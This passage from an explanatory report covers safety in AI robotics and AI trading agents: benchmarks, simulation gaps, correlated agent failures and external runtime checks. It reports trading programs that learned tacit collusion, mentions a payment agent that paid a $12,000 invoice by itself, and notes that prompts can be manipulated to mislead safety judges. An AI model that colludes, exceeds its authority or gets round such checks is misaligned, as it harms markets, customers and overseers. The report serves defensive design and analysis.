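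The models in that study date from September 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. Hansen and Xu reported that Gemini Robotics ER 2 outperformed its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. They also found that it could halt a humanoid when someone came close and resume work once the area was clear. These are the developer's own results. Google DeepMind cautioned in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that the person detection in earlier models was not "a guaranteed safety-rated system", a status factories require of equipment they rely on to protect people.

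The newest version of the test, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to what a planner does. According to Parada, it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls to or from a VLA, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it's uncertain. Outside Google, *LEASH* (2026) introduces RoboRisk, a test covering six newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It proposes a safety layer around the model because it doesn't treat current models' reasoning as sufficient protection. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) provides open-source software for running such tests on robots, which should make it easier for outsiders to check developers' claims.

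Better recognition may also come too late to help. In HazardArena, the judge that used both text and images averaged 3.04 seconds per answer. A gripper moving at 25 centimetres a second travels 76 centimetres in that time, enough to carry a bottle from the sink to the bucket. Smaller models answer faster, but Jindal and colleagues found that they generally recognised less. A robot could wait for the answer before each risky movement, but it would then work more slowly.

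### When the kitchen changes

Even a robot that handles the two bottles correctly may fail if someone moves the lamp. This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it is used in. For a VLA, a small change to the scene can alter thousands of pixels at once.

Suppose someone knocks a fixed camera so that it turns by 5 degrees. A bottle one metre away now appears almost 9 centimetres from its old position (100 × tan 5° ≈ 8.7). If the robot has learned to reach for where the bottle appears in the image, it may close its gripper on air. Changes in other conditions can affect different stages:

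| Change | How it might cause an error |
|---|---|
| Lighting | Glare hides the warning on a label |
| Camera angle | The robot misjudges the bottle's position |
| Object position | The arm has to reach in a way it hasn't practised |
| Wording | "Tip the rest in" doesn't match any instruction in training |

Glare is especially troublesome because it may stop the robot from recognising the hazard without affecting how well it picks up and pours the bottle. Its task success then wouldn't fall, so a test team that varies the lighting should measure the robot on dangerous instructions as well as safe ones.

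In its physical trials, HazardArena moved objects by up to 5 centimetres and turned them by up to 15 degrees, within a fixed workspace. Such small variations are sensible for comparing safe and dangerous instructions, but the resulting rates apply to that workspace and not to kitchens in general. Google DeepMind (2026) acknowledges that its on-device VLA has limited ability to generalise to tasks outside its training distribution.

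A robot's success rate can vary widely between tasks that sound similar. One weak source, a trade summary that gmagazine republished, reports results for Gemini Robotics 2. A humanoid picked up objects from a shelf in 76.3% of trials, from a table in 68.4% and from the floor in 45.7%, though the floor task also required it to crouch, so these figures don't isolate the effect of position. With more dexterous hands, it unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of trials but screwed in a bulb in only 36%. A buyer who saw only the unscrewing demonstration would have badly overestimated the robot's ability to replace a bulb.

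### From simulation to a real arm

Developers run many dangerous robot tests in simulation because it would be unethical to, for example, repeatedly let a robot pour limescale remover into bleach in front of a child. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, calls existing simulators only a partial solution and warns that safety guarantees from virtual tests often fail to transfer to the real world.

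Friction is one reason a grip that works in simulation can fail on a real robot. A gripper with two flat fingers holds a bottle of mass m if 2μN ≥ mg, where N is the force with which each finger presses, μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 1-kilogram bottle weighs about 9.8 newtons. If the simulator assumes a dry bottle with μ = 0.5, fingers pressing with 15 newtons each can support 15 newtons, which is enough to hold it. If the real bottle is wet and μ is 0.2, the same force supports only 6 newtons, and the bottle falls.

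Contact is also hard to simulate. A real plug can catch on the edge of a socket, bend slightly and then slip in, and small errors in the simulated shapes or forces can change the result. Chen and colleagues noted that completion rates in simulation are sensitive to contact thresholds and to how stable the grasp is, which is partly why they also recorded commits.

Delay matters because people and objects keep moving while the model computes. The VLA on the Franka arm ran twice a second, so a child's hand moving at 25 centimetres a second could travel 12.5 centimetres between decisions. A simulator that pauses during each computation would make the robot's reactions unrealistically fast. Real sensors are also noisy. A simulator can provide a bottle's exact position, but a depth camera might misplace a transparent bottle by a centimetre or more, enough for the robot to knock it over.

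HazardArena suggests that robots' success rates in simulation can be higher or lower than on physical hardware, so engineers can't treat simulated results as an upper limit. In simulation, π0 completed the safe handover to a baby in 71% of runs and the dangerous one in 67%. On the physical arm, the rates rose to 89% and 82%. For the outlet task, the rate fell from 47% to 33% for the safe version and from 44% to 25% for the dangerous one. The physical set-ups weren't exact copies of the simulated ones, so the simulator may not be responsible for all of the difference. But a developer who relied on the simulated handover would have underestimated how often the real robot would hand over something dangerous.

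The overall pattern carried over from simulation to the real robot better than the exact rates did. In both settings, the original π0 followed dangerous instructions nearly as often as safe ones, and refusal training greatly reduced how often it followed the dangerous ones. This makes sense if the robot mainly failed to tell safe situations from dangerous ones, since a bad decision to use the socket doesn't depend much on friction. But simulation also differs from reality in ways that affect recognition. A robot might read the warning on a clean, evenly lit virtual bottle and miss it on a real one with a torn label and limescale remover running down the side.

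## Failures that many agents share

An agent that sells a customer's shares on 1% of trading days looks harmless when someone tests it alone. If 100 customers each have one and the agents decide independently, about one agent sells on an average day. Ten or more sell on the same day about once in 50,000 years, and the chance that all 100 sell on a given day is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. Now suppose all the agents run on the same model and the same trigger, such as a certain kind of headline, causes every sale. Each agent still sells on only 1% of days, but they all sell on the same days, two or three times a year.

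The agents can all sell together even if their triggers only partly overlap. If only a tenth of each agent's sales came from the shared trigger, all 100 agents would still sell together on 0.1% of days, or about once every four years.

Splitting the customers between two models with unrelated triggers helps in one way and hurts in another.

| Arrangement | Average sales a day | Chance that all 100 sell | Chance that at least 50 sell |
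|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 1 | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | Practically zero |
| Two models, 50 agents each | 1 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| One model | 1 | 1% | 1% |

With two models instead of one, a complete sell-off is 100 times rarer, but a sell-off by at least half of the agents is twice as common. Which is better depends on whether the market can absorb 50 sales at once.

A team that tests one agent at a time would get the same result for all three arrangements. To tell them apart, it would have to put many agents in the same situation and count how many sell together.

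### How agents come to act together

| Pattern | What happens | In finance | In robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herding | Agents react alike to the same information | Thousands of agents sell after one headline | Every delivery robot picks the same shortcut |
| Feedback | Each action triggers more of the same | Sales lower the price, which leads other agents to sell | A stalled robot blocks an aisle, and the detours jam the next one |
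| Tacit collusion | Agents keep prices away from competitive levels without any agreement | Trading programs learn not to compete too hard | No close physical equivalent |
| Common-cause failure | One fault or event makes many systems fail together | A model provider's outage stops agents at many firms | A faulty map update reaches a whole fleet |

These patterns can combine. A false price from a data supplier might lead many agents to sell, and their sales might push the real price down far enough to make others sell too.

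### Do AI traders think alike?

There is some evidence that AI agents share failures. The three models that Wang and Saxena tested nearly always sold after an unsourced report of an investigation. They also cite a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. The usual formula for the effective number of forecasters is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If this formula applies here, ρ was about 0.68, and even a thousand such forecasters would be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

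Better models may not solve this. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, and his colleagues gave seven language models 64 scenarios that varied a stock's valuation, price momentum, volatility and analyst ratings. The more capable models gave more uniform answers across the scenarios, according to Klement's *The downside of AI for investment analysis*. Some of this uniformity is desirable, since a good analyst shouldn't change her mind because of noise. But it also means investors who consult these models would diversify less than they think.

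Meng and Chen, of New York University, studied nearly one million institutional fund holdings and found that portfolios had become more similar as AI spread through the industry, especially at firms that used it more (*Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading*, The Straits Times). This doesn't prove that AI caused the change, because firms that adopt AI early may have other things in common, such as a preference for large technology stocks.

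Advice alone can produce a crowded trade. Most professional investors still make the final decision themselves, so any convergence in their portfolios can't be attributed to AI having the authority to execute trades. But if 100,000 customers receive the same advice to sell, they will read it at different times and some will ignore it, whereas orders from 100,000 agents that reach the same conclusion may all arrive within a few minutes.

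There is also evidence against herding. In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the start-up Nof1, eight leading models traded US technology stocks with $10,000 each. Under the same prompt, Grok 4.20 placed 158 trades and Qwen placed 1,418. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that Claude mostly bet on rising prices, while Gemini also bet on falling ones. The contest was short and far from rigorous, but differences this large suggest that the models do not all trade alike.

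Language models may herd less than people. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Anne Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding, with language models in place of human traders. In these experiments, each trader gets a private clue about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. The models relied on their own clues more than human participants had, although instructions to maximise profit could induce them to follow the crowd.

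These findings can be reconciled. The Federal Reserve experiments tested whether traders copy each other, but agents that never copy anyone can still sell at the same time if they all read the same headline and interpret it the same way.

How similarly the models behave also seems to depend on the situation. In Wang and Saxena's test, the models followed quite different strategies when there was no news, much like those in Alpha Arena, but adopted similar ones after an alarming report. A regulator who measured correlation only on ordinary days could therefore conclude that the market was diverse enough to be safe, even though the models might act alike after alarming news.

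### When selling causes more selling

Suppose every $1 of sales lowers the price enough to trigger another $k of sales. If k is below 1, total sales are 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) times the initial sale, which is twice the initial sale when k is 0.5 and ten times when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the selling stops only when buyers step in or the sellers run out of shares.

Funds can amplify a market fall without using AI. Some leveraged exchange-traded funds promise investors twice the daily return of the market. A fund with $100 million of investors' money does this by holding $200 million of shares. If the market falls 5%, the shares are worth $190 million and the investors' money shrinks to $90 million. The fund should now hold only $180 million of shares, so it sells $10 million into a falling market. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) noted that rebalancing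 by leveraged funds can amplify falls in share prices, citing recent volatility in South Korea.

The best-known precedent for trading agents is the flash crash of May 6, 2010. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets. On the afternoon of the crash, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

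High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and then began trading them among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The extra volume raised the program's quota, so it sold faster, even though there were hardly any new buyers. The price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. The exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Meanwhile, some shares in the stock market had traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

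Observers still dispute how much of the crash to blame on this one sale. The exchange's operator thought the regulators gave the sale too much weight, and a British trader later pleaded guilty to placing orders in the same market that he meant to cancel. But the selling program worked as designed, and testing it alone at normal trading volumes would probably not have revealed a problem.

Wang and Saxena used a crash of this size as a benchmark for AI agents. They measured how three models traded, then put hundreds of simulated agents that made similar decisions into an artificial market. The price fell 9.2% without the agents and 17.3% with 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell. The choice of model matters because DeepSeek usually sold after a 6% fall in the earlier test, while Luna never did. Luna agents would presumably not have deepened the crash this way.

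The researchers also ran the simulation with one fake headline and no initial crash. With 400 agents, the market crashed every time, because each agent sold its whole position in one order and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle.

American exchanges pause trading in a single stock when its price hits a limit, but this safeguard wasn't triggered in any of 300 simulated runs with a fake headline. In the real market, the pause begins only after the price has stayed at its limit for 15 seconds, so it can miss a crash that ends sooner. Automatic halts and loss limits outside the model prevented both kinds of crash in the simulation.

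### Collusion and runs without a plan

Agents can also make a market worse by trading too little. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which a few speculators have private information about an asset's value. If they all trade on it aggressively, the price soon reflects the information and most of the profit disappears. Each earns more if they all hold back, but any one of them could then gain by trading more aggressively than the rest.

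The speculators were programs that used *Q-learning*, a trial-and-error method. Such a program keeps a score for each action, adjusts the score after seeing the result, and mostly picks the action with the highest score. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they learned to hold back and earned more than they would have under competition. They did so in two ways:

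- **Punishment.** When there was little random trading, an unusual price revealed that someone had traded too hard. The programs learned to respond with a spell of aggressive trading, which made breaking ranks unprofitable.
- **Biased learning.** In noisier markets, an aggressive trade sometimes lost money through bad luck. The program then gave up on aggressive trading and never discovered that it paid off on average.

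In both cases, prices became less informative and the market became less liquid, so it was harder to trade without moving the price. Competition law mostly targets agreements, and there was no agreement in either case.

The same bias can have the opposite effect on trading volume. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, simulated investors who could stay in a mutual fund or redeem their shares. If many redeem at once, those who stay can lose money, as in a bank run. The investors trained with Q-learning all redeemed, even when the fund's investments were strong. The researchers attribute this to the *hot stove effect*, named after a cat that burns itself once and never sits on a stove again, even a cold one.

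Suppose a program scores staying in the fund at 5 and redeeming at 3, and moves a score 30% of the way towards each new result. If it stays and gets −5 on one bad day, its score for staying falls to 5 + 0.3 × (−5 − 5) = 2. This is below 3, so it redeems from then on. Unless it tries staying again, its score for staying will remain at 2, however well the fund does.

Anand and colleagues ran the same game with language models. The models never redeemed when the fund's investments were strong, but their decisions were hard to predict when the investments were middling. So a result about one kind of AI trader may not hold for another. Dou, Goldstein and Ji's study, for example, is better evidence about programs that learn from repeated trading than about a brokerage customer's chatbot, which doesn't normally retrain itself after each trade.

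Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

### What a simulated market leaves out

A simulation can show that a crash is possible and why it happens, but not how likely it is in a real market, mainly because the researchers decide how much money the agents control compared with everyone else. Wang and Saxena write that Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. If each account held $200 of the same stock, the total would be $30 million, which is trivial for Microsoft but more than a day's trading in many small companies.

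Simulated agents also tend to be more alike than real customers. Real customers give their agents different goals, such as saving for retirement or making quick profits, and check their accounts at different times, which should spread out their trades. Real markets also have bargain hunters who might buy after prices fall, and brokers who might block an order.

Other omissions lead simulations to understate risk. Many simulations cover a single asset, so they miss how losses can spread between markets. For example, a fund that loses money on shares may have to sell bonds to raise cash, which can push bond prices down too. Another omission is that the dealers who normally buy may withdraw in a crash, as many did in 2010.

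The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, is now building a more detailed simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. In BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language-model agents will act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, and the researchers will compare their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. They want to learn how the agents interpret information and respond to constraints, and which conditions make their decisions more or less correlated. According to the project's summary sheet, they will also study behaviour under stress and explore ways to change it. The project began in 2026 and had not published any results by late August.

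The comparison with rule-based managers is a good design choice because a crash in a market of language models is little evidence against the models if simple rules would have caused the same crash. Testing whether agents are worse than people would require adding people to the experiment.

### The Bank of England's concern

The Bank of England became more concerned about agents during 2026. In April, Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee that financial firms hadn't yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would pose systemic risk, and rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). By June, she was warning that agents responding similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility in times of stress.

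The Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject in November, after several consumer agents launched abroad. It was concerned about bank deposits as well as share prices. Agents that work as intended could still speed up withdrawals if they all respond to the same information or incentives, leaving banks and authorities less time to react.

Suppose a bank has £10 billion of deposits, a fifth of which belongs to customers whose agents look for the best interest rate. A rival raises its rate by 0.3 percentage points. Most of these customers would have taken months to switch on their own, if they switched at all, but their agents might move the whole £2 billion in an afternoon. Every customer is better off and no agent has made a mistake, but the bank has to find £2 billion by the evening. The Bank of England noted that some banks have already restricted outside agents' access to customer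 accounts. These restrictions may also protect banks from competition.

In her June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a question for research, not a formal proposal. She also suggested exploring whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals.

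Circuit breakers already exist. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, for example. A breaker aimed only at AI agents would be harder to design:

- Exchanges would have to know which orders come from agents. The Financial Policy Committee wants to be able to trace which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions, but it raised this in connection with consumer agents, not as part of a circuit breaker.
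- Stopping every agent would remove buyers as well as sellers.
- An agent that has bought shares but not yet hedged them would be stuck with the risk.
- Agents that expect a halt might sell early to avoid getting trapped, which would bring the halt closer.

A general halt doesn't require identifying the agents, and the five-second pause in 2010 suggests that even a short halt can help. A halt also gives people time to check whether a headline is true. But it might only postpone the selling if the agents still treat the headline as true when trading resumes.

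Breeden acknowledged that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey in October on firms' use of agents. Only 2% of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy, while 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Financial Policy Committee also judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions still appeared limited.

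This is a good reason to doubt that agents will cause a market crash this year, but a weaker reason to delay preparing for one. In the same survey, 46% of respondents had agents that could take actions within defined restrictions, and a firm can loosen a restriction much faster than a regulator can design and test a circuit breaker. The survey also covers financial firms, not the retail customers who have connected agents to their own accounts.

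### One supplier, many failures

Agents can fail together even if they share only a supplier. The Bank of England said recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft showed how a problem at one provider can affect many financial firms at once. Breeden cited a faulty software update by the security company CrowdStrike, which disrupted businesses around the world in 2024.

An agent that goes offline may leave trading positions that nobody is watching. A firm can arrange a backup model from another provider, but if its competitors choose the same backup, the firms may overload it when they all need it at once.

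British authorities can directly oversee suppliers that the Treasury designates as *critical third parties*. The Treasury added five to the list on November 17, 2026. The Bank expects this regime to only partly address some of the risks from frontier AI.

### When a whole fleet stops

Robots that run the same software can also fail together. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and to many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff that it was safe to proceed, and the power cut caused a surge of these requests. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply and added to the congestion.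 Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waiting for confirmation is a sensible precaution for a single car, but it caused trouble when many cars did it at the same time and relied on the same staff. Suppose each car in a fleet of 800 asks for help once every four hours, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. That makes 200 requests an hour, which two people can handle. If a power cut leads half of the cars to ask every five minutes, those cars alone send 4,800 requests an hour, enough work for 40 people.

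Human drivers also slow down at dark traffic lights, and some handle them badly, but they don't all wait for an answer from the same office. A low crash rate would not have revealed this weakness, because a car waiting at a junction may block a fire engine without causing a crash.

Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. Shared software helps here because one improvement reaches the entire fleet, whereas a city can't retrain all its human drivers overnight. A bad update can spread just as widely, but an operator can guard against that by releasing each update to a few cars first. Gradual release doesn't protect against a power cut, which affects every car in the area at once.

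## Limits enforced outside the model

In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, agents could still propose panicked sales, but halts and loss limits prevented crashes by keeping those sales from reaching the market. Engineers call this approach *runtime assurance*. A complex component proposes an action, and a simpler, independent component checks it and permits, alters or replaces it.

Enforcing limits outside the model replaces the human reviewer with software. Software can keep up with the agent, but it can apply only the rules someone has written, using whatever data it receives.

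### The Simplex pattern

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, a form of runtime assurance, in the 1990s. It supplements a complex controller with a monitor that checks how close the system is to danger, a simple fallback controller, and a switch that hands control to the fallback when the system gets too close.

Suppose a neural network drives a warehouse truck at up to 2 m/s. The fallback brakes in a straight line at 2 m/s², so the truck needs v²/2a = 1 metre to stop from full speed. The monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, and the truck can travel another 0.2 metres between runs. The switch must therefore activate the brakes whenever the laser scanner measures less than 1.2 metres of free space ahead.

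To show that the truck won't hit a stationary obstacle in front of it, engineers have to show that the scanner measures distance correctly, that the monitor and switch work on time, and that the brakes deliver 2 m/s². They don't have to show anything about the network, which has millions of parameters, because the truck wouldn't hit the obstacle even if the network's commands were random. The proof relies only on a short formula and those components, so the developer can update the network without redoing this part of the safety argument.

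The argument holds only if the fallback leads to a safe state and doesn't depend on whatever has just failed. Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre met neither condition.

Kim and colleagues argue that robots with large AI models need such checks at two points. A *decision gate* screens plans and sends bad ones back for replanning, while an *action gate* filters the movement commands. A model that judges plans can hallucinate or be misled by a manipulated prompt, so a bad plan may still reach the action gate. Kim and colleagues also want the checks to be impossible to bypass, which rules out a safety instruction in the model's prompt.

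### Keeping a robot away from people

Braking hard is a crude fallback for a robot that works near people all day. A *control barrier function* slows it gradually instead.

Let d be the distance between the robot and a person, and suppose the robot must never come closer than 0.5 metres. The safety margin is h = d − 0.5, and the robot is safe as long as h ≥ 0. The barrier condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

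This lets the margin shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it remains. If the person stands still and the robot drives straight towards her at speed v, then dh/dt = −v, and the condition becomes

v ≤ α(d − 0.5)

With α = 1 per second, a robot 1.5 metres away may approach at up to 1 m/s. At 1 metre the limit is 0.5 m/s, and at 0.5 metres the robot has to stop. A robot that always approaches at the maximum permitted speed has a margin of h(0)e^(−αt). If it starts at 1.5 metres, its margin falls from 1 metre to 37 centimetres after one second and 5 centimetres after three, but never reaches zero.

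The filter passes any speed within the limit and otherwise substitutes the nearest permitted one. At 1.5 metres, it leaves a model output of 0.6 m/s unchanged but reduces 1.4 m/s to 1 m/s. When the robot can move in several directions, the filter selects the velocity u that minimises ‖u − u_model‖² while meeting the barrier condition. This slows movement towards the person without changing sideways movement.

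A larger α makes the robot more productive but requires better brakes. A robot at the limit has to decelerate at αv. If α is 1 and the robot is moving at 1 m/s, that is a gentle 1 m/s². With α = 10, the robot could keep moving at 1 m/s until it was 60 centimetres away, but it would then have to brake at 10 m/s², which is more than most wheeled robots' tyres allow.

The rule assumes that the person stands still and that the machine obeys speed commands at once. Neither is true in a factory. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066, for robots that share a workspace with people, uses a *protective separation distance* that accounts for human movement, reaction time and braking. In simplified notation:

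S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, T_r is the system's reaction time, and T_s is the robot's stopping time. The table defines the other terms and shows the calculation for an invented example.

| Term | What it covers | Example | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_h(T_r + T_s) | The person walks on while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
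| v_r T_r | The robot moves on before it starts braking | 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| B | The robot's braking distance | From 1 m/s to a stop in 0.3 s | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it | Assumed | 0.20 m |
| Z | Errors in the measured positions of person and robot | Assumed | 0.11 m |
| S | Total | | 1.20 m |

This robot must begin stopping when someone comes within 1.2 metres. More than half of that distance accounts for the person's walking, which the barrier rule did not include.

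The formula also shows why the check belongs in a fast, separate component. The VLA that controlled the Franka arm in HazardArena ran twice a second. If the robot detected people with a model that slow, T_r could be 0.5 seconds and S would rise to 2.24 metres. At 1.5 metres, where the simple barrier rule allows 1 m/s, the robot would already be 74 centimetres too close.

### A barrier filter on a VLA

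*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a barrier filter called AEGIS that can be added to a vision-language-action model (VLA) without retraining it. A vision-language model uses the instruction to identify the one object most likely to get in the way. A detector locates that object, depth cameras measure its shape, and the software encloses the object and the robot's gripper in separate ellipsoids. The filter then changes the VLA's commands only as much as needed to keep the ellipsoids apart.

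In 1,600 simulated runs with everyday objects in the robot's way, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9% when the arm could move but not rotate its gripper, and from 17.1% to 68.9% with full movement. The robot also completed more of its tasks, partly because it no longer knocked over objects that then hid its target. The filter's calculation took about a third of a millisecond, compared with roughly 17 milliseconds for the vision-language-action (VLA) model.

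Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoid encloses all of it. Nearly a third of the runs with full movement still included a collision, and they attribute most of these collisions to errors in identifying or enclosing the obstacle. For example, the software discards the farthest 20% of an object's measured points as probable noise, which can cut off a real handle. The filter also constrains only the gripper, so the robot's elbow can still hit something.

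The component with the proof is simple, but it depends on a large vision-language model to name the obstacle. This loses some of the advantage of Simplex, where the truck's scanner only has to measure distance. A robot could stay clear of every object without the large model, but then it couldn't pick anything up.

### Turning written rules into checks

A distance rule can't stop a robot from pouring limescale remover into bleach. Two recent systems try to enforce rules against such actions by using a language model to read the input and ordinary software to make the decision.

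Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, present SafeGate, which checks a command before the robot plans anything. A language model looks for hazards in the task, the surroundings and the user. It considers physical and psychological harm, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangerous consequences, such as an object left where someone will trip. The software matches each hazard to a template in a library that people have written. Fixed rules then produce one of three decisions:

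- Reject the command if it involves a severe hazard that nothing can prevent.
- Defer to a person if critical information is missing, or if no template covers the hazard.
- Authorise it otherwise.

An authorised command comes with a contract listing conditions that must always hold, conditions to check before particular actions, and conditions that stop the robot. Software checks the plan against the contract and keeps checking as the robot carries it out. Once the software has halted the robot, the planner can't restart it.

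The researchers compared SafeGate with two earlier systems that rely on constraints, SELP and RoboGuard, and with two language models judging commands directly.

| Method | Safe commands accepted (%) | Unsafe commands accepted (%) | Ambiguous commands deferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8 | 0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8 | 0 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0 | 0 | 71.7 |
| SELP | 85.5 | 26.0 | Cannot defer |
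| RoboGuard | 74.7 | 39.0 | Cannot defer |

SafeGate also used GPT-4o, so it accepted many more safe commands than GPT-4o alone because of its structure rather than a better model. However, it asked for clarification on only 28.3% of the ambiguous commands. Obi and colleagues say it resolved some of the others by reasoning, but acknowledge that this part needs more work. The 230 commands were synthetic, the researchers wrote the initial templates themselves, and they report only qualitative results from a real robot. SafeGate also received a written description of each scene, so in the kitchen example it could catch the danger only if that description mentioned the bleach.

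*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to translate existing safety rules, such as those in manuals and chemical warnings, into a fixed set of fields. A compiler turns these fields into a monitor that checks each proposed movement against a record of what every container holds. For a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach, the fields name both substances, cover pouring, transferring and mixing, and specify that the monitor should block the action.

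The headline result, a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8%, compares LabGuard with monitors built from an untrained model's translations, not with a robot that has no monitors. In a separate replay of 70 unsafe scenarios, LabGuard caught 41. With perfect translations it would have caught 54, so translation errors explain 13 of the 29 misses. The other 16 required types of monitor that LabGuard lacked, such as one that tracks the heat of a reaction. Better language models should reduce translation errors, but someone would still have to write the missing monitors.

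All of LabGuard's tests were in simulation, where the software always has an accurate record of what is in each container. A real laboratory robot would have to keep that record itself, and the record would become wrong if someone topped up a beaker without logging it.

### Training safety into the model

The main alternative is to make the model itself safer. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a household robot's VLA in simulation to complete tasks while keeping its safety violations under a limit. The scenes included narrow corners, fragile objects close together, and knives balanced on edges. They looked for the policy with the highest expected reward J_r among those whose expected total number of violations J_c stayed within the limit. In practice, they minimised −J_r + λJ_c, raising the weight λ when there were too many violations.

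This method cut the cumulative violation score by 83.58% on average compared with the best earlier method, and task success rose slightly. Violations still occurred. On the hardest task, finding and picking up an object, the average score fell from 43.4 to 8.1 per run.

A limit on expected cost is also different from a limit on every action. An average of one violation per run could mean one in each run, or none in 99 runs and 100 in the other. Zhang and colleagues found in tests that rare and extreme failures were much less severe after training, but a test can't establish a limit that the robot physically cannot exceed. *ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises such soft penalties for leaving some violations in place or making robots too cautious. It trains the model to pursue its task in safe regions and focus on recovery near unsafe ones, and reports 57% lower safety costs on average than SafeVLA.

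Training has an advantage over filters because a trained robot can learn to take a different route, whereas a filter intervenes in a plan that the model made without accounting for it. Hu and colleagues found that AEGIS sometimes lifted the arm to heights that were rare in the VLA's training data, after which the VLA behaved erratically. On the longest tasks with full movement, the filter reduced the success rate from 54.3% to 46.3%. A sensible design would use both, with training to make dangerous proposals rare and a filter to stop those that remain. The developer could also train the VLA on the unfamiliar positions that the filter moves the arm into.

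### Limits on orders and payments

In finance, external checks are easier to build because the action already has a price, a size and a recipient. A *pre-trade control* is an automatic check that an order must pass before it reaches the market.

A *price collar* rejects orders too far from the current price. If a stock trades at $200 and the collar is 5%, the software blocks any order to buy above $210. If an agent meant to spend $500 but entered 500 shares, a cap on order value would block the resulting $100,000 order.

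Limits on single orders don't prevent a large position from building up in small steps. For that, a firm needs an exposure check:

|holdings + open orders + new order| ≤ limit

The check counts purchases as positive and sales as negative. Suppose the limit is $10,000, the account holds $6,000 of a stock, and an order to buy another $2,500 hasn't been filled yet. If the agent now tries to buy $2,000 more, the sum is $10,500, so the check rejects the order. A check that left out open orders would have calculated $8,000 and accepted the order.

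Even this formula can allow too large a position if it subtracts open sales from open purchases. Suppose the account also has an open order to sell $4,000. The formula would allow a new $5,000 purchase, since 6,000 + 2,500 − 4,000 + 5,000 = 9,500. But if both purchases go through and the sale doesn't, the account will hold $13,500. A safer check ignores open sales when the agent tries to buy, and open purchases when it tries to sell.

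Other controls restrict who can act:

- *Least privilege* gives an agent only the access it needs. An agent that drafts payments should have an access token that can't send them, unlike the one that paid the $12,000 invoice by itself.
- *Dual authorisation* requires two people to approve an action. If each catches 70% of errors independently, together they catch 91% (1 − 0.3²). The benefit disappears if the second person approves whatever the first one did.
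- A *signed payment mandate* is a digital statement of what the customer has authorised, such as up to €200 at one shoe shop before Friday. The customer signs it with a cryptographic key that the agent doesn't have, and the payment provider checks each payment against it. If the agent changes the amount, the signature no longer matches. But the mandate can't tell whether the shoes fit.
- A *kill switch* should run outside the agent's own software, so that it still works when the agent doesn't.

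### What American and European rules require

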